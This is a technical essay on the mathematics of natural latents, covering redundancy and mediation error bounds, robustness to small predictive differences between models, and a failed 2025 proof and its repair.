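With more than two observables, redundancy can mean two different things. Strong redundancy requires that any single observable reveals the latent. Weak redundancy requires only that the latent can still be recovered after any single observable is dropped. (With two observables these are the same, since dropping one leaves one.)

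The two can differ greatly. Suppose 24 instruments measure the same Gaussian quantity, each with noise half as large as the quantity's spread. A single reading lacks 2.14 bits of the information that all 24 together give about the quantity, while any 23 readings together lack only 0.03 bits.

Under strong redundancy, the bound does not grow with the number of variables. The proof in *stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* uses only two non-overlapping groups of observables. Extra observables can even help, because they provide more pairs of groups to choose from.

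Under weak redundancy, no single observable gives much information about $\Lambda'$, so the proof has to handle the observables one at a time. For each one, it allows a mediation error (the information that observable shares with the others once $\Lambda$ is known) and a redundancy error (the information it adds about $\Lambda'$ beyond what the others give). Summing over all $n$ observables gives a bound of $n(\epsilon_{med}+\epsilon_{red})$.

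Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge the problem in their example of 1,000 rolls of a biased die. Any 999 rolls give almost the same estimate of the bias as all 1,000, so weak redundancy holds. But they call the resulting bound "quite poor", because it scales with the number of observables. They propose treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the other 500 as a second, which they expect to give much better bounds.

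Carol's coin is a good test of this, though the paper does not use it as one. Suppose her 2,000 flips are 2,000 separate observables, and $\Lambda'$ is the median of the first batch as before. Dropping one flip from that batch matters only if the other 999 are split 500 to 499 in the direction that lets the last flip decide the median. This has a probability of one in 1,000, so the redundancy error is 0.001 bits. But 1,000 flips each contribute that much, for a total of one bit. The median is a yes-or-no quantity with at most one bit of entropy, so the bound is uninformative. With the flips grouped into two batches, each observable's error is 58 times larger, but the bound falls to 0.12 bits.

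The remedy does less well on the die itself. If the latent is the exact bias, each roll adds about 0.0036 bits to what the other 999 reveal, and the sum over all the rolls is 3.6 bits. With two blocks of 500, each block adds about 2.5 bits to the other, for a total of 5 bits. Here grouping makes the bound somewhat worse. (For comparison, 1,000 rolls reveal about 18 bits about the bias in total.)

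These results differ because some latents are coarser than others. A large batch of flips almost always determines coarse information, such as which side came up more often, but never the last digits of a continuous bias. Grouping works best when the concept is coarse or is rounded first.

### A correlation of one per cent, 4,096 times over

The mediation error is zero in the coin and die examples. It is unlikely to be zero for a latent in a network, and small mediation errors can also accumulate. The following calculation, which is not from Wentworth and Lorell's papers, shows how fast.

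Suppose a latent $\Lambda$ explains nearly all the dependence among $n$ Gaussian variables, but every pair keeps a correlation of $r = 0.01$ once $\Lambda$ is known. The mediation error for all $n$ variables is the KL divergence between their joint distribution given $\Lambda$ and a distribution that treats them as independent. For equally correlated Gaussians it is

$$-\tfrac12\log_2\!\big[(1-r)^{n-1}\,(1+(n-1)r)\big].$$

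| Number of variables | Mediation error, all separate | Mediation error, two equal blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00007 bits | 0.00007 bits |
| 64 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 512 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| 4,096 | 27 | 1.7 |
| 1,048,576 | 7,600 | 5.7 |

A researcher who checked the variables two at a time would find an error of less than 0.0001 bits and would probably call the latent an excellent mediator. Over 4,096 variables, the same latent's error is 27 bits. After the first thousand or so, each additional variable adds about 0.007 bits to the error.

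Grouping the variables greatly reduces the mediation error. With two blocks of 2,048 variables, the error counts only the information one block carries about the other and ignores dependence inside each block. It then grows by about half a bit each time the number of variables doubles.

But 1.7 bits is still a lot for two blocks whose members are almost uncorrelated, and a loose bound can't explain it this time, because the formula is exact. The leftover correlation behaves as if every variable depended weakly on a hidden factor $F$. A single variable gives almost no information about $F$, but averaging 2,048 of them gives a lot, because the independent noise cancels and the contribution of $F$ remains. The averages of the two blocks have a correlation of 0.95.

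The latent is therefore incomplete. Adding $F$ to it makes mediation exact, which a sharper proof would not have done. The redundancy error for $F$ is 0.48 bits per block, close to the half-bit limit for Gaussian variables. In Carol's case, by contrast, the latent was sound, and the separate-flip bound of one bit was an artefact of the proof.

The table also suggests how to choose groups when applying the theorem. If a single variable reveals $\Lambda'$, the researcher can use two single variables, with a mediation error of 0.00007 bits. If it takes 64 variables, two blocks of 64 have an error of 0.12 bits. Two blocks of 2,048 have an error of 1.7 bits, which the researcher has to accept only if smaller blocks don't reveal $\Lambda'$. Larger groups reveal more about $\Lambda'$ but also pick up more of what $\Lambda$ misses, so the best choice is usually the smallest pair of groups that reveals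 $\Lambda'$ well enough.

### Who chooses the blocks?

The theorems don't include a method for grouping variables. In the March 2025 version of Wentworth and Lorell's paper, Alice and Bob have to agree on how to divide $X$ into $n$ observables. In the September version, they have to agree on a division into only two. This assumption is weaker, but how $X$ is divided still affects which latents exist.

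In *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, three flips of a biased coin have no natural latent, because a single flip can't reveal the bias, but two sets of 500 flips do have one. For dogs, Wentworth and Lorell use random sets of 1,000 or 10,000 dogs as the parts instead of individual dogs. A particular dog might have three legs, but each large set gives a fair estimate of what dogs are generally like.

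The Ising model, a standard toy model of a magnet, is a grid of tiny magnets that tend to line up with their neighbours. If the parts are single magnets, there is no natural latent, because neighbours influence each other directly. If the parts are large chunks far from each other, there is a natural latent, which depends on how strongly neighbours align. When the alignment is weak, distant chunks are independent and the latent is empty. When it is strong, most of the grid points the same way, and that shared direction is the latent.

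In these cases grouping reveals a latent that the smaller parts did not have. Grouping can also replace one latent with another. If two pistons containing gases at different temperatures push against each other, the chunks of gas inside one piston share its temperature and the pressure. The two pistons share only the pressure, so temperature is no longer a latent when each piston is treated as a single block.

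The same thing happens with exact natural latents in Karakasis and Saad's case, where $X_1$ contains $U$ and $V$, $X_2$ contains $V$ and $T$, and $X_3$ contains $T$ and $U$. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are in one block and $X_3$ is in the other, the natural latent is $T$ and $U$ together. Pairing $X_2$ with $X_3$ instead gives $U$ and $V$, and pairing $X_1$ with $X_3$ gives $V$ and $T$, so each grouping has a different latent.

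Wentworth and Lorell reply that many ways of dividing a system typically lead to approximately the same latent. This is convincing for a gas or a magnet, where almost any two distant chunks will work. But it depends on having a notion of distance and on the shared quantity being present everywhere. The pistons have a notion of distance, but their shared quantity isn't present everywhere.

Searching for good blocks by brute force is infeasible, because there are $2^{4095}$ ways to split 4,096 variables into two groups, a number with more than 1,200 digits. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* (2025), a post about how to learn a hierarchy of abstractions from data, describes a procedure that goes through every subset of the variables and extracts what its members share. The post acknowledges that this is computationally intractable and that a practical version would need a heuristic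 for choosing which groupings to try. In the discussion below the post, the author accepts that one set of variables can have different latents at different levels of grouping, and suggests keeping a latent over coarse groups only if it contains something that the latents over finer groups do not.

The right block size also varies within a single object. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* points out that recognizing a dog takes far fewer atoms if they include a strand of its DNA than if they come from random places in its body. A rule such as "use any 2% of the atoms" ignores this difference.

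In the comments on *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, Wentworth and Lorell agree that neither form of redundancy suits such concepts. Strong redundancy is too strict because nobody can recognize a dog from one atom. Weak redundancy only requires that the dog stay recognizable after losing any one atom, when it could lose many more. They would like an intermediate condition under which any latent that can be recovered from most random 2% samples of the variables must also explain most of the dependence among the variables, with an error that shrinks as the samples get smaller.

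They also describe a counterexample, in which a code spreads a message over many variables so that any 2% of them recover it and any one of them reveals nothing. Their construction needs each variable to hold an enormous amount of information, so they hope to exclude such codes by limiting the size of the variables. This looks too optimistic, because Shamir's secret-sharing scheme, a standard method in cryptography, does something similar with small variables. It can divide a secret among 4,096 shares of only 13 bits each, so that any 82 recover it and any 81 reveal nothing. Once the secret is known, any 81 shares still determine all the others, so the secret is a very poor mediator. Networks commonly store each activation in 16 bits, which is enough to hold one share. Natural data probably contain no code this contrived, but a theorem would need an assumption that rules such codes out, and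 a size limit alone would have to be very strict.

### Many latents and many steps

Errors also add up when an argument combines several results. Wentworth and Lorell give the rules in the appendix to the September paper. Under their "Frankenstein rule", if a distribution approximately satisfies several patterns of independence, and those patterns all allow the same ordering of the variables, then it also approximately satisfies a new pattern made from parts of them. The new error is at most the sum of the old ones. Attaching a copy of a nearly determined variable to a pattern adds that variable's own error, while restating a pattern in a weaker form adds no error.

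The sums arise because KL divergence splits into one term for each variable. In a comment on Wentworth and Lorell's post about the paper, a reader notes that the appendices rely heavily on this additivity, and asks which of its properties the proofs need, so that others could try different measures of error. Additivity keeps the proofs short but makes their bounds looser than necessary. The stitched pattern takes each variable's term from only one of the original patterns, while the proof of the Frankenstein rule adds the terms from all of them. A researcher who knew how each error was distributed among the variables could drop the unused terms and get a tighter bound.

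For a chain of translations, the uncertainty after the last step is at most the sum of the uncertainties at each step. If each step leaves up to 0.12 bits, as in Carol's case, the bound exceeds one bit after nine steps, so it guarantees nothing about a yes-or-no concept. If everyone in the chain makes the same predictions about the same two observables, the chain is unnecessary, because the theorem applies directly between the first person and the last.

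Chains matter more for concepts that consist of several latents over different variables, and Wentworth and Lorell expect most everyday concepts to be of this kind. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* proposes a hierarchy in which a factor is a natural latent over the variables below it only after conditioning on the other factors above those variables. An error in a high-level factor would therefore affect everything below it. The post assumes that deterministic functions can separate the factors at least approximately, and it gives no bounds on how such errors would accumulate.

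Having many latents side by side is less of a problem. If a thousand yes-or-no concepts each leave 0.12 bits of uncertainty, the total can reach 120 bits, but each concept is as reliable as it would be alone. The number of concepts matters when all of them must be right at once. If mistakes are independent, Carol's actual error rate of 1.3% gives her about a one in two chance of translating 50 concepts without error.

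### Is it enough to use a few variables at a time?

There is a good reply to much of this. The translation guarantee needs only one pair of observables, and Wentworth and Lorell say explicitly that the pair need not include everything the agents observe. To show that Alice's concept of temperature has a counterpart in Bob's model, it is enough to find two chunks of gas that both reveal the temperature, and the other million chunks never enter the calculation. (A factor of $n$ does return, for a different reason, when the two agents' predictions differ slightly.)

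This reply refutes the claim that the theorem must fail in high dimensions. The bound for two groups depends on how well each group reveals the concept and how much else the groups share, and the number of variables in the world does not appear in it. When the variables are parts of a network's input, such as passages of a text or patches of an image, a researcher can often choose sensible groups by picking two parts that are far apart. She may need a different pair for each concept, which increases the work but not the error in any one translation.

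It helps much less if the observables are the units of a layer, the individual numbers that make up its activation. Units have no natural positions, so "far apart" has no obvious meaning for them. If someone shuffled the units of an ordinary fully connected layer and rearranged the weights on either side to match, the layer would compute the same thing, so the order in which units are stored gives no information about which ones belong together.

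The researcher could instead use random blocks of units. Suppose ten of a layer's 4,096 units carry some concept, any one of the ten is enough to reveal it, and all the units have the leftover correlation of 0.01 from the example above. If she splits the layer into two random halves, both will almost certainly contain at least one of the ten, but the mediation error is 1.7 bits. If she picks two random blocks of 41 units, the error is only 0.06 bits, but the chance that both blocks contain one of the ten is less than 1%. Two well-chosen units would avoid both problems, but she could choose them only if she already knew where the network represents the concept.

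## Do the results hold when two models predict slightly differently?

The results do not always hold when two models predict slightly differently. The translation guarantee requires Alice and Bob to have exactly the same predictive distribution, and two separately trained networks never do. Wentworth and Lorell describe their theorems as robust to approximation, but they mean robust to errors in mediation and redundancy, not to differences in prediction. They had already published a counterexample in June 2024, in which two agents make similar predictions by the theory's own measure but have completely different natural latents. Several repairs work for that example, but each has a limit that matters for trained networks.

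### A channel that copies or scrambles

The counterexample in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* is a communication channel. The input $X_1$ is a million random bits, and the output $X_2$ is also a million bits. Either the channel works and the output is a perfect copy of the input (distribution $P_0$), or it is broken and the output is unrelated random bits (distribution $Q_0$). Alice is almost certain that it works and Bob is almost certain that it is broken. Each gives the other possibility a probability of $2^{-50}$, about one in a quadrillion:

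$$P = (1-2^{-50})\,P_0 + 2^{-50}\,Q_0,\qquad Q = 2^{-50}\,P_0 + (1-2^{-50})\,Q_0.$$

If the output matches the input, Alice's probability for that outcome was about $2^{50}$ times Bob's. If it doesn't match, Bob's was $2^{50}$ times Alice's. The KL divergence is therefore about 50 bits in each direction.

This is small, even though Alice and Bob expect opposite things, because Bob would learn quickly from the output if the channel worked. Suppose it does work and he reads the output one bit at a time. At first he treats each bit as a coin toss, so his log loss on each is one bit higher than Alice's. After about 50 matches in a row he thinks the channel is as likely to be working as not, and soon afterwards he predicts the remaining 999,950 bits almost as well as she does.

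Both agents have excellent natural latents:

- Bob can use an empty latent. It is perfectly redundant, and its mediation error is the mutual information between input and output under his distribution. That is a million bits times $2^{-50}$, or about $2^{-30}$ bits (a billionth of a bit).
- Alice can use the message itself, $\Lambda = X_1$. It mediates exactly and the input determines it. The output fails to determine it only if the channel is broken, so the redundancy error is again about $2^{-30}$ bits.

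If the theorem tolerated small differences in prediction, Bob's latent would nearly determine Alice's. But his is empty and hers contains a million bits.

The example can be made arbitrarily extreme. With an $N$-bit channel and a probability of $2^{-M}$ for the other case, the divergence is about $M$ bits, the errors are about $N/2^M$ bits, and the latents differ by $N$ bits. For a trillion-bit channel and $M=100$, the divergence only doubles, to 100 bits, and the errors fall to about $2^{-60}$ bits. So no bound on the difference between the latents can be proportional to the divergence.

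### Is 50 bits a small difference?

Fifty bits is small compared with a million, but it is still a lot of evidence. Language models commonly differ by this much. For example, if one model's predictions diverge from another's by 0.05 bits per token (a word or word fragment), the two models are 50 bits apart after 1,000 tokens. This example does not come from the natural latents literature.

Real models differ by more than this. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) estimated the divergence between many pairs of models on 10,000 texts averaging 972 bytes. The last column below shows those estimates multiplied by 972.

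| Pair of models | Bits per byte | Bits per average text |
|---|---|---|
| Same 410-million-parameter design, different random seeds | about 0.1 | about 100 |
| Different sizes in the same family | 0.15 to 1.7 | 150 to 1,650 |
| Before and after fine-tuning (median) | 0.40 | 390 |
| Before and after rounding the weights to 8 bits (median) | 0.44 | 430 |

Two models that differ only in their random seed are therefore 50 bits apart after about 500 bytes, which is fewer than 100 words of English.

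The guarantee still fails when the divergences are much smaller. Suppose Alice gives the working channel a probability of 0.1%, while Bob still gives it $2^{-50}$. The divergence is 0.04 bits in one direction and 0.001 in the other. Bob's empty latent is as good as before under his own distribution, but under Alice's it leaves 1,000 bits unexplained, because a million bits match one time in a thousand. Alice can instead use a latent that equals the message if the output matches the input and is blank otherwise. This latent mediates almost perfectly, and either end of the channel determines it to within 0.011 bits. It contains 1,000 bits on average, while Bob's contains none.

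### What real models disagree about

The counterexample disproves a general theorem, but it doesn't show that two trained networks differ the way Alice and Bob do. One commenter on the post objects that two agents trained on somewhat different data may not disagree in this way.

We can't settle this from the divergence alone, because it adds up disagreements of every kind. Two language models could be 50 bits apart because one slightly prefers "big" and the other "large" in a thousand places, which would hardly affect their concepts. Alice and Bob are 50 bits apart because they disagree about one thing, whether $X_2$ copies $X_1$, and that determines everything the two observables share. Each is also extremely confident. If two networks were both trained on many documents that repeat themselves and many that don't, neither should give either case a probability as low as one in a quadrillion.

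A disagreement can be mild when there is no such question, as with Gaussian variables. Suppose Alice thinks two observables have a correlation of 0.99, and Bob thinks it is 0.9. The divergence between their models is 1.0 bits if Alice is right and 4.8 bits if Bob is. The observables share 2.8 bits in Alice's model and 1.2 bits in Bob's, so the gap in content is 1.6 bits, about the same size as the disagreement.

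This offers limited reassurance about text and images. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices*, a July 2026 post about the Gaussian case, notes that Gaussian methods provably cannot cover distributions like the one in the counterexample, which nearly split into separate cases. Text often splits into cases. For instance, a document may be in French or English, and a quotation may be exact or a paraphrase.

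### Would another measure of distance help?

The tiny-mixtures post considers replacing KL divergence because Alice's and Bob's distributions are intuitively very different. Wentworth and Lorell are reluctant to do so because they hope to connect the theory to thermodynamics, which requires information-theoretic bounds.

An obvious candidate is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two agents give the same event. In the original counterexample, Alice is nearly certain that the output will match and Bob is nearly certain that it won't, so their distance is almost 1, the maximum. Requiring a small distance therefore excludes that case. But in the version where Alice gives the working channel a probability of 0.1%, the distance is only 0.001 and the latents still differ by 1,000 bits, a thousandth of the channel's capacity. So any bound based on total variation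 has to grow with the size of the observables.

A commenter suggests comparing what the two models imply about the effects of actions. The commenter argues that abstractions exist to help an agent control the world, so two models are close if they lead to similar policies. The idea is reasonable, but the commenter doesn't offer a theorem to support it.

A similar theorem applies to the vectors that networks compute. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that turn each input and each possible output into a vector, and give high probability to outputs whose vectors align with the input's. Many classifiers and language models have this form. If two such networks make exactly the same predictions, and their vectors are varied enough to span the whole space, a linear transformation turns one network's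 vectors into the other's.

The result fails when the predictions are only close in KL divergence. Two image classifiers can arrange their classes around a circle in different orders, with each placing pictures of cats near its own "cat" vector and pictures of trucks near its own "truck" vector. As the probability both give to the same label approaches one, the divergence falls towards zero. But the arrangements stay different, and no linear transformation connects them. Nielsen and colleagues found something similar in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Some performed about equally well but had substantially different representations.

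This failure differs from Alice and Bob's. Alice and Bob expect different things to happen, while the classifiers agree about almost everything that happens and disagree only on how to rank the unlikely wrong answers. In both cases, though, a large structural difference has little effect on the KL divergence.

Nielsen and colleagues also define a distance based on the variance of log-probabilities, which is sensitive to disagreements about improbable outputs. If two networks are within $\epsilon$ by this measure, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most $2M\epsilon$, where $M$ is the number of dimensions. With several thousand dimensions, $\epsilon$ has to be very small for the bound to be useful. On synthetic data, wider networks were closer by this distance and had more similar representations. The theorem is about linear similarity between vectors, so it doesn't establish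 mediation or redundancy, but it shows that an exact result can be extended to the approximate case with the right distance.

### Choosing a more robust latent

Another option is to keep KL divergence and choose latents more carefully. The post proposes resampling, which builds a new latent $X'$ by drawing each observable afresh from its distribution given all the others:

$$P[X'=x'\mid X=x] = \prod_i P[X_i = x'_i\mid X_{\ne i}=x_{\ne i}].$$

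Alice's resampled latent for the channel is usually two copies of the message, though each copy has a $2^{-50}$ chance of being noise. Bob's is usually noise, though each half has a $2^{-50}$ chance of being a copy of the message. The two latents still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal on average, but for any given value of the latent, Alice and Bob agree to within about 100 bits on what it implies about the channel.

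On July 9, 2024, Wentworth and Lorell added a general bound to the post. For any two distributions over $n$ observables,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(P[X'\mid X]\,\|\,Q[X'\mid X])\big]\;\le\; n\,D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q),$$

where the average is over $X$ drawn from $P$. The proof is short.

1. Both agents draw the parts of $X'$ separately, so the left side is a sum of $n$ terms, one for each observable.
2. By the chain rule, each term equals the total divergence between $P$ and $Q$ minus their divergence over the other $n-1$ observables. It therefore cannot exceed the total.
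3. Adding up $n$ such terms gives the bound.

(It doesn't rely on a separate proof about resampling that failed in 2025.)

The post calls this bound "mediocre" because of the factor of $n$, and says a better proof could probably improve it a lot. The subtraction in step 2 is usually large. If the 1,000 tokens in the illustration above were independent, the left side would be exactly 50 bits, but the bound would be 50,000 bits.

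However, no proof can remove the factor without further assumptions. Suppose Alice and Bob both regard $n$ bits as random, except that Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the number of ones is even, and Bob thinks the chance is 50%. Their divergence is 0.53 bits. Any $n-1$ of the bits look completely random to both of them, so there is nothing to subtract in step 2, and the left side is exactly $n$ times the divergence, or about $0.53n$ bits. The channel works the same way with $n=2$, which is where its 100 bits come from. Using only a few observables at a time, as the post suggests, keeps the factor small.

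The channel example has an even simpler repair, which the post doesn't mention. Alice and Bob can both use the latent from the 0.1% example, which is the message if the output matches and a blank if it doesn't. Its errors are about $2^{-44}$ bits or less under either of the original distributions. Both agents compute it by the same rule, and each value has the same implications for both. They disagree only about how often it will be blank. One commenter similarly argues that realistic agents would keep a separate set of concepts and a probability for each hypothesis, instead of deriving one latent from the mixture. However, Bob has little reason to use the message-or-blank latent, since he expects it to be blank practically every time, so a researcher who searched his mind for Alice's concept might not find it.

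### Latents that survive a change of weights

In August 2024, Wentworth and Lorell published a theorem that can help identify latents of this kind. It concerns a mixture of several distributions over the same observables. If a latent is natural to within some error for every choice of mixture weights, it is natural to within that error under each distribution separately, because one choice puts all the weight on that distribution.

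As the weight moves from a working channel to a broken one, the worst error is a million bits for both the empty latent and $\Lambda=X_1$, but only one bit for the message-or-blank latent.

For redundancy, a single mixture is enough. The error under each component is at most the mixture's error divided by that component's weight, so in an equal mixture of two models' predictions, each model's error is at most twice the mixture's. The bound is nearly useless when a component's weight is tiny, and the channel example shows that it can't be improved much. Alice's latent has a redundancy error of $2^{-30}$ bits, and the broken channel has a weight of $2^{-50}$ in her distribution. The bound therefore allows an error of $2^{20}$ bits, or about a million, if the channel really is broken, and the actual error is also about a million bits.

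Wentworth and Lorell also argued for a weaker condition, under which the error only has to have a zero gradient with respect to the mixture weights. For mediation, however, the error has to stay the same over a range of weights, and a zero gradient at one set of weights doesn't guarantee that. Suppose that in one distribution a second coin toss always matches the first, and in another it never does. In an equal mixture the two tosses are independent, so a constant mediates exactly. The error is then zero, the smallest possible value, so its gradient is zero too. But under either distribution alone, the constant leaves one bit of dependence between the tosses unexplained.

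A researcher with two networks could test a candidate latent under each network's own predictions. If the latent is natural under both, each network's mediators must approximately determine it, even if the networks don't agree exactly. But she has to find a latent that passes both tests, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that one exists.

### Relying on the world instead of the predictions

If Alice and Bob disagree, they could settle the dispute with an experiment, by sending a single transmission through the channel. Wentworth and Lorell make this point about the counterexample in general, since agents with different predictive distributions must expect different observations. This is a good answer for two scientists who can run the experiment and both learn from it, but it is less useful to someone comparing two finished networks, who would have to find the inputs that reveal the disagreement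 and then retrain at least one of the networks.

The tiny-mixtures post also suggests building the theory around one true distribution. Both agents would look for latents that are natural in the world, as far as they can tell. The theorems would need only that one distribution, but neither agent can observe it fully. If the channel works but Bob has never used it, his empty latent seems natural to him even though it misses a million bits.

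*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* goes further and does without probabilities. It imagines a customer and a bartender who each look for the shortest description of the same set of drinks, with every drink encoded as a string of bits. Each of them splits the description into a shared part $\Lambda$ and a separate remainder for each drink. Mediation means that $\Lambda$ and all the remainders together are close to the shortest description of the whole set. Redundancy means that $\Lambda$ and any one remainder are close to the shortest description of that drink. If the customer's $\Lambda$ satisfies mediation to within $\epsilon$ bits and the bartender's $\Lambda'$ satisfies redundancy to within $\epsilon'$, then

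$$K(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda)\;\le\; O\big(\epsilon+\epsilon'+\log K(x)\big),$$

where $K$ is Kolmogorov complexity and $x$ is the whole set of strings. So a short program can translate the customer's concept into the bartender's.

This version handles the channel well. Once Alice and Bob have both seen the input and the output, the shared part is the message if the two strings match, and there is no shared part if the strings are unrelated. Their earlier expectations hardly matter. If they measure description length with different programming languages, the length of the program needed to simulate one language in the other only adds to the error terms.

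But instead of making the same predictions, the two agents now have to see the same strings, which the post calls its "most egregious simplification". That assumption might hold for two networks trained on the same corpus, but not for a network and a person. Shortest descriptions are also uncomputable, and a trained network doesn't find them. A reviewer of the post says it contains no rigorous example of this kind of natural latent.

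### Should a little evidence change a concept?

Several commenters on the tiny-mixtures post question whether robustness is desirable. One imagines an experiment that decides between two competing theories of how to predict brain activity. The result may fit in a few bits, yet researchers who read the paper should reorganize many of their concepts. The number of bits also depends on what persuades someone, which could be the raw data, the paper, or just the abstract and the authors' names. The size of an update therefore has no fixed relation to the size of the system it is about.

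This is a convincing account of how one mind should learn, since Bob should change his concepts after 50 matching bits. But it doesn't help with translation between two minds, because the guarantee fails when one has seen the decisive evidence and the other hasn't. An AI system that predicts much better than people may often have seen decisive evidence that they haven't.

Another commenter compares these cases to phase changes and would be more comfortable if they were rare. The Ising model has such a phase change at the critical alignment strength, where distant chunks begin to share a direction. Two physicists with slightly different estimates of the alignment strength will have different latents if the critical value lies between their estimates, and nearly the same latents otherwise. The Ising model has a single such point, and its location is known, but nobody knows how many a network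 trained on text has, or where they are.

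## Which proofs about approximation failed, and what replaced them?

In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell published a proof meant to show that whenever data have an approximate stochastic natural latent, they also have a deterministic one that is nearly as good. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a fatal error in it that October. In August 2026, Lorell posted a computer-checked proof of a similar statement. This settles the question in principle, but the constant in the new theorem is still too large for it to be useful on most data. The translation guarantee does not depend on either proof.

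### Why the two forms had to be connected

The deterministic form gives the cleaner guarantee that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's. Wentworth and Lorell used the stochastic form in the March 2025 version of their paper, and could show only that Alice's latent is a stochastic function of Bob's. They later called that version "mediocre" and blamed the stochastic form. They had used it because they worried that the deterministic form was too narrow to fit real systems, where estimates are noisy.

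A comment on *$500 Bounty Problem*, the April 2025 post in which Wentworth and Lorell offered a reward for connecting the two forms, describes a bag of 32 coins. Each coin has a five-bit label that fixes its chance of heads, in equal steps from 0 for 00000 to 1 for 11111. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it in two runs of 200. The label mediates exactly between the runs. One run leaves about 1.7 bits of uncertainty about the label, so the label is far from deterministic, but its stochastic redundancy error is a little under half a bit.

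The last digits of the label cause most of the uncertainty, and the obvious remedy is to drop them. By a rough normal approximation, this is what happens:

| Bits of the label kept | Mediation error | Uncertainty left after one run |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 bits | 1.7 bits |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.1 |

With three bits, both errors are about half a bit, only slightly more than the stochastic error of the full label. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that something similar is always possible. They wanted to show that if a stochastic natural latent has errors of at most $\epsilon$, then a deterministic one exists with errors of about $2\epsilon$ or $3\epsilon$. The bound had to hold for both large and small $\epsilon$ and shrink to zero as $\epsilon$ did.

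### The 2025 proof

Four months later, Wentworth and Lorell announced a two-part proof of their own, with a bound of $9\epsilon$, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*.

The first part was resampling, which replaced a stochastic natural latent $\Lambda$ with a fresh value $\Lambda'$ drawn from $P[\Lambda\mid X_1]$. The draw depends only on $X_1$, so $\Lambda'$ is independent of $X_2$ given $X_1$, and one of the two redundancy errors is exactly zero. A separate theorem was supposed to keep the other redundancy error below $9\epsilon$. It also covered mediation, because the three stochastic conditions are symmetric, with each of $X_1$, $X_2$ and $\Lambda$ mediating between the other two.

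In the second part, they took a latent at least as good as $\Lambda'$ for which no error could fall without another rising. When one redundancy error is zero, the equations for such an optimum require any two latent values that can both occur with the same observables to imply the same distribution over $X_2$. Merging these values makes no error worse, and once all of them are merged, the observables determine the latent.

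One reader illustrated this with temperature, which affects whether a bathroom mirror is foggy and whether skin has goose pimples. Neither the mirror nor the skin reveals the exact temperature. The proof would merge temperatures into two values, one for those at which the mirror fogs and one for the rest, so an observer could tell the value by looking at the mirror. Another commenter noted that this works only if skin changes at about the same temperature as the mirror. Otherwise, temperature wasn't an approximate natural latent to begin with.

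The second part needed the first. When Wentworth and Lorell optimized latents numerically without resampling, the results often lacked the structure that makes merging harmless. So everything rested on the theorem in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, which they proved in three steps:

1. Replace $\Lambda$ with a variable that equals $\Lambda$ with some small probability $\alpha$ and is otherwise blank. Every error shrinks by the same factor $\alpha$. If the theorem failed anywhere, it would therefore also fail for arbitrarily small errors, so a proof for small errors is enough.
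2. When two distributions are close, their KL divergence (measured with natural logarithms) is approximately $2\sum_x(\sqrt{P(x)}-\sqrt{Q(x)})^2$. This is twice the square of an ordinary straight-line distance, the Hellinger distance.
3. Straight-line distances obey the triangle inequality. Three short hops connect the distribution of $\Lambda'$ given $X_1$ to its distribution given $X_2$. Three hops of equal length cover at most three times the distance, and squaring gives the factor of 9.

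### Small differences, large ratios

The mistake is in going from step 1 to step 2. The approximation in step 2 requires $P(x)/Q(x)$ to be close to 1, but shrinking both probabilities by the same factor doesn't change their ratio. If $P$ gives some outcome a probability of $0.5\alpha$ and $Q$ gives it $0.005\alpha$, the difference goes to zero as $\alpha$ does, but the ratio is always 100. The true divergence is then 2.2 times the approximation, however small $\alpha$ becomes. For a ratio of a million it is 6.4 times, and this factor grows without limit as the ratio increases.

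Besides the gap in the proof, Gillen and Harwood had a counterexample, which showed that the theorem itself was false. In its first version, the resampled latent's error was more than 10 times the larger of the two original redundancy errors, but the theorem allowed at most 9 times. With Lorell's help, they strengthened the counterexample until the ratio grew without bound. One of the test cases had probabilities around $10^{-91}$. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic is unreliable at that scale, and both pairs of researchers had at first dismissed such cases as rounding errors. Gillen and Harwood spent a day looking for a bug in their code before they began to doubt the theorem.

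A simpler example, which isn't theirs, shows why the theorem fails. Suppose a lamp ($X_1$) is lit on one day in a million. A bell ($X_2$) rings on 99% of the days when the lamp is lit and never on other days. On one in a thousand of the days when the bell rings, a clerk writes a note. The latent $\Lambda$ is whether there is a note.

Someone who knows whether the bell rang learns nothing more about the note from the lamp. Someone who sees the lamp learns only about $10^{-11}$ bits more about the note from the bell, on average. If we redraw the note using the lamp alone, it will sometimes appear when the lamp is lit but the bell is silent, which never happened before. The lamp is lit on only one silent day in 100 million, so an observer who knows only that the bell is silent considers a note practically impossible. Learning that the lamp is lit makes a note 100 million times more likely, and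 the KL divergence includes the logarithm of that factor. The new redundancy error is about 18 times the old one, and would be about 32 times if the lamp were lit on one day in a trillion.

So the resampled latent can be much less redundant than the original, at least when measured in bits. After checking the counterexample, Wentworth and Lorell thought there was an over 80% chance that this was a fatal flaw for "a pretty big chunk" of their theory.

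### Repairing the resampling step

Wentworth and Lorell first proposed summing over the latent before comparing distributions, so that every error would concern predictions about the observables and not anyone's internal variables. A commenter pointed out that this is useless for redundancy, and they agreed. The redundancy conditions restrict how the latent depends on the observables but don't restrict the distribution of the observables, so the error is always zero once the latent is summed out.

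They then proved a weaker result about KL divergence. Define three distributions:

$$Q = P[X]\,P[\Lambda\mid X_1],\qquad S = P[X]\,P[\Lambda\mid X_2],\qquad R = P[X]\,Q[\Lambda\mid X_2].$$

In $Q$ the latent depends only on $X_1$, and in $S$ only on $X_2$. $R$ comes from imposing the first restriction and then the second. The result is that the errors simply add:

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,R)\;\le\; D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)+D_{KL}(P\,\|\,S).$$

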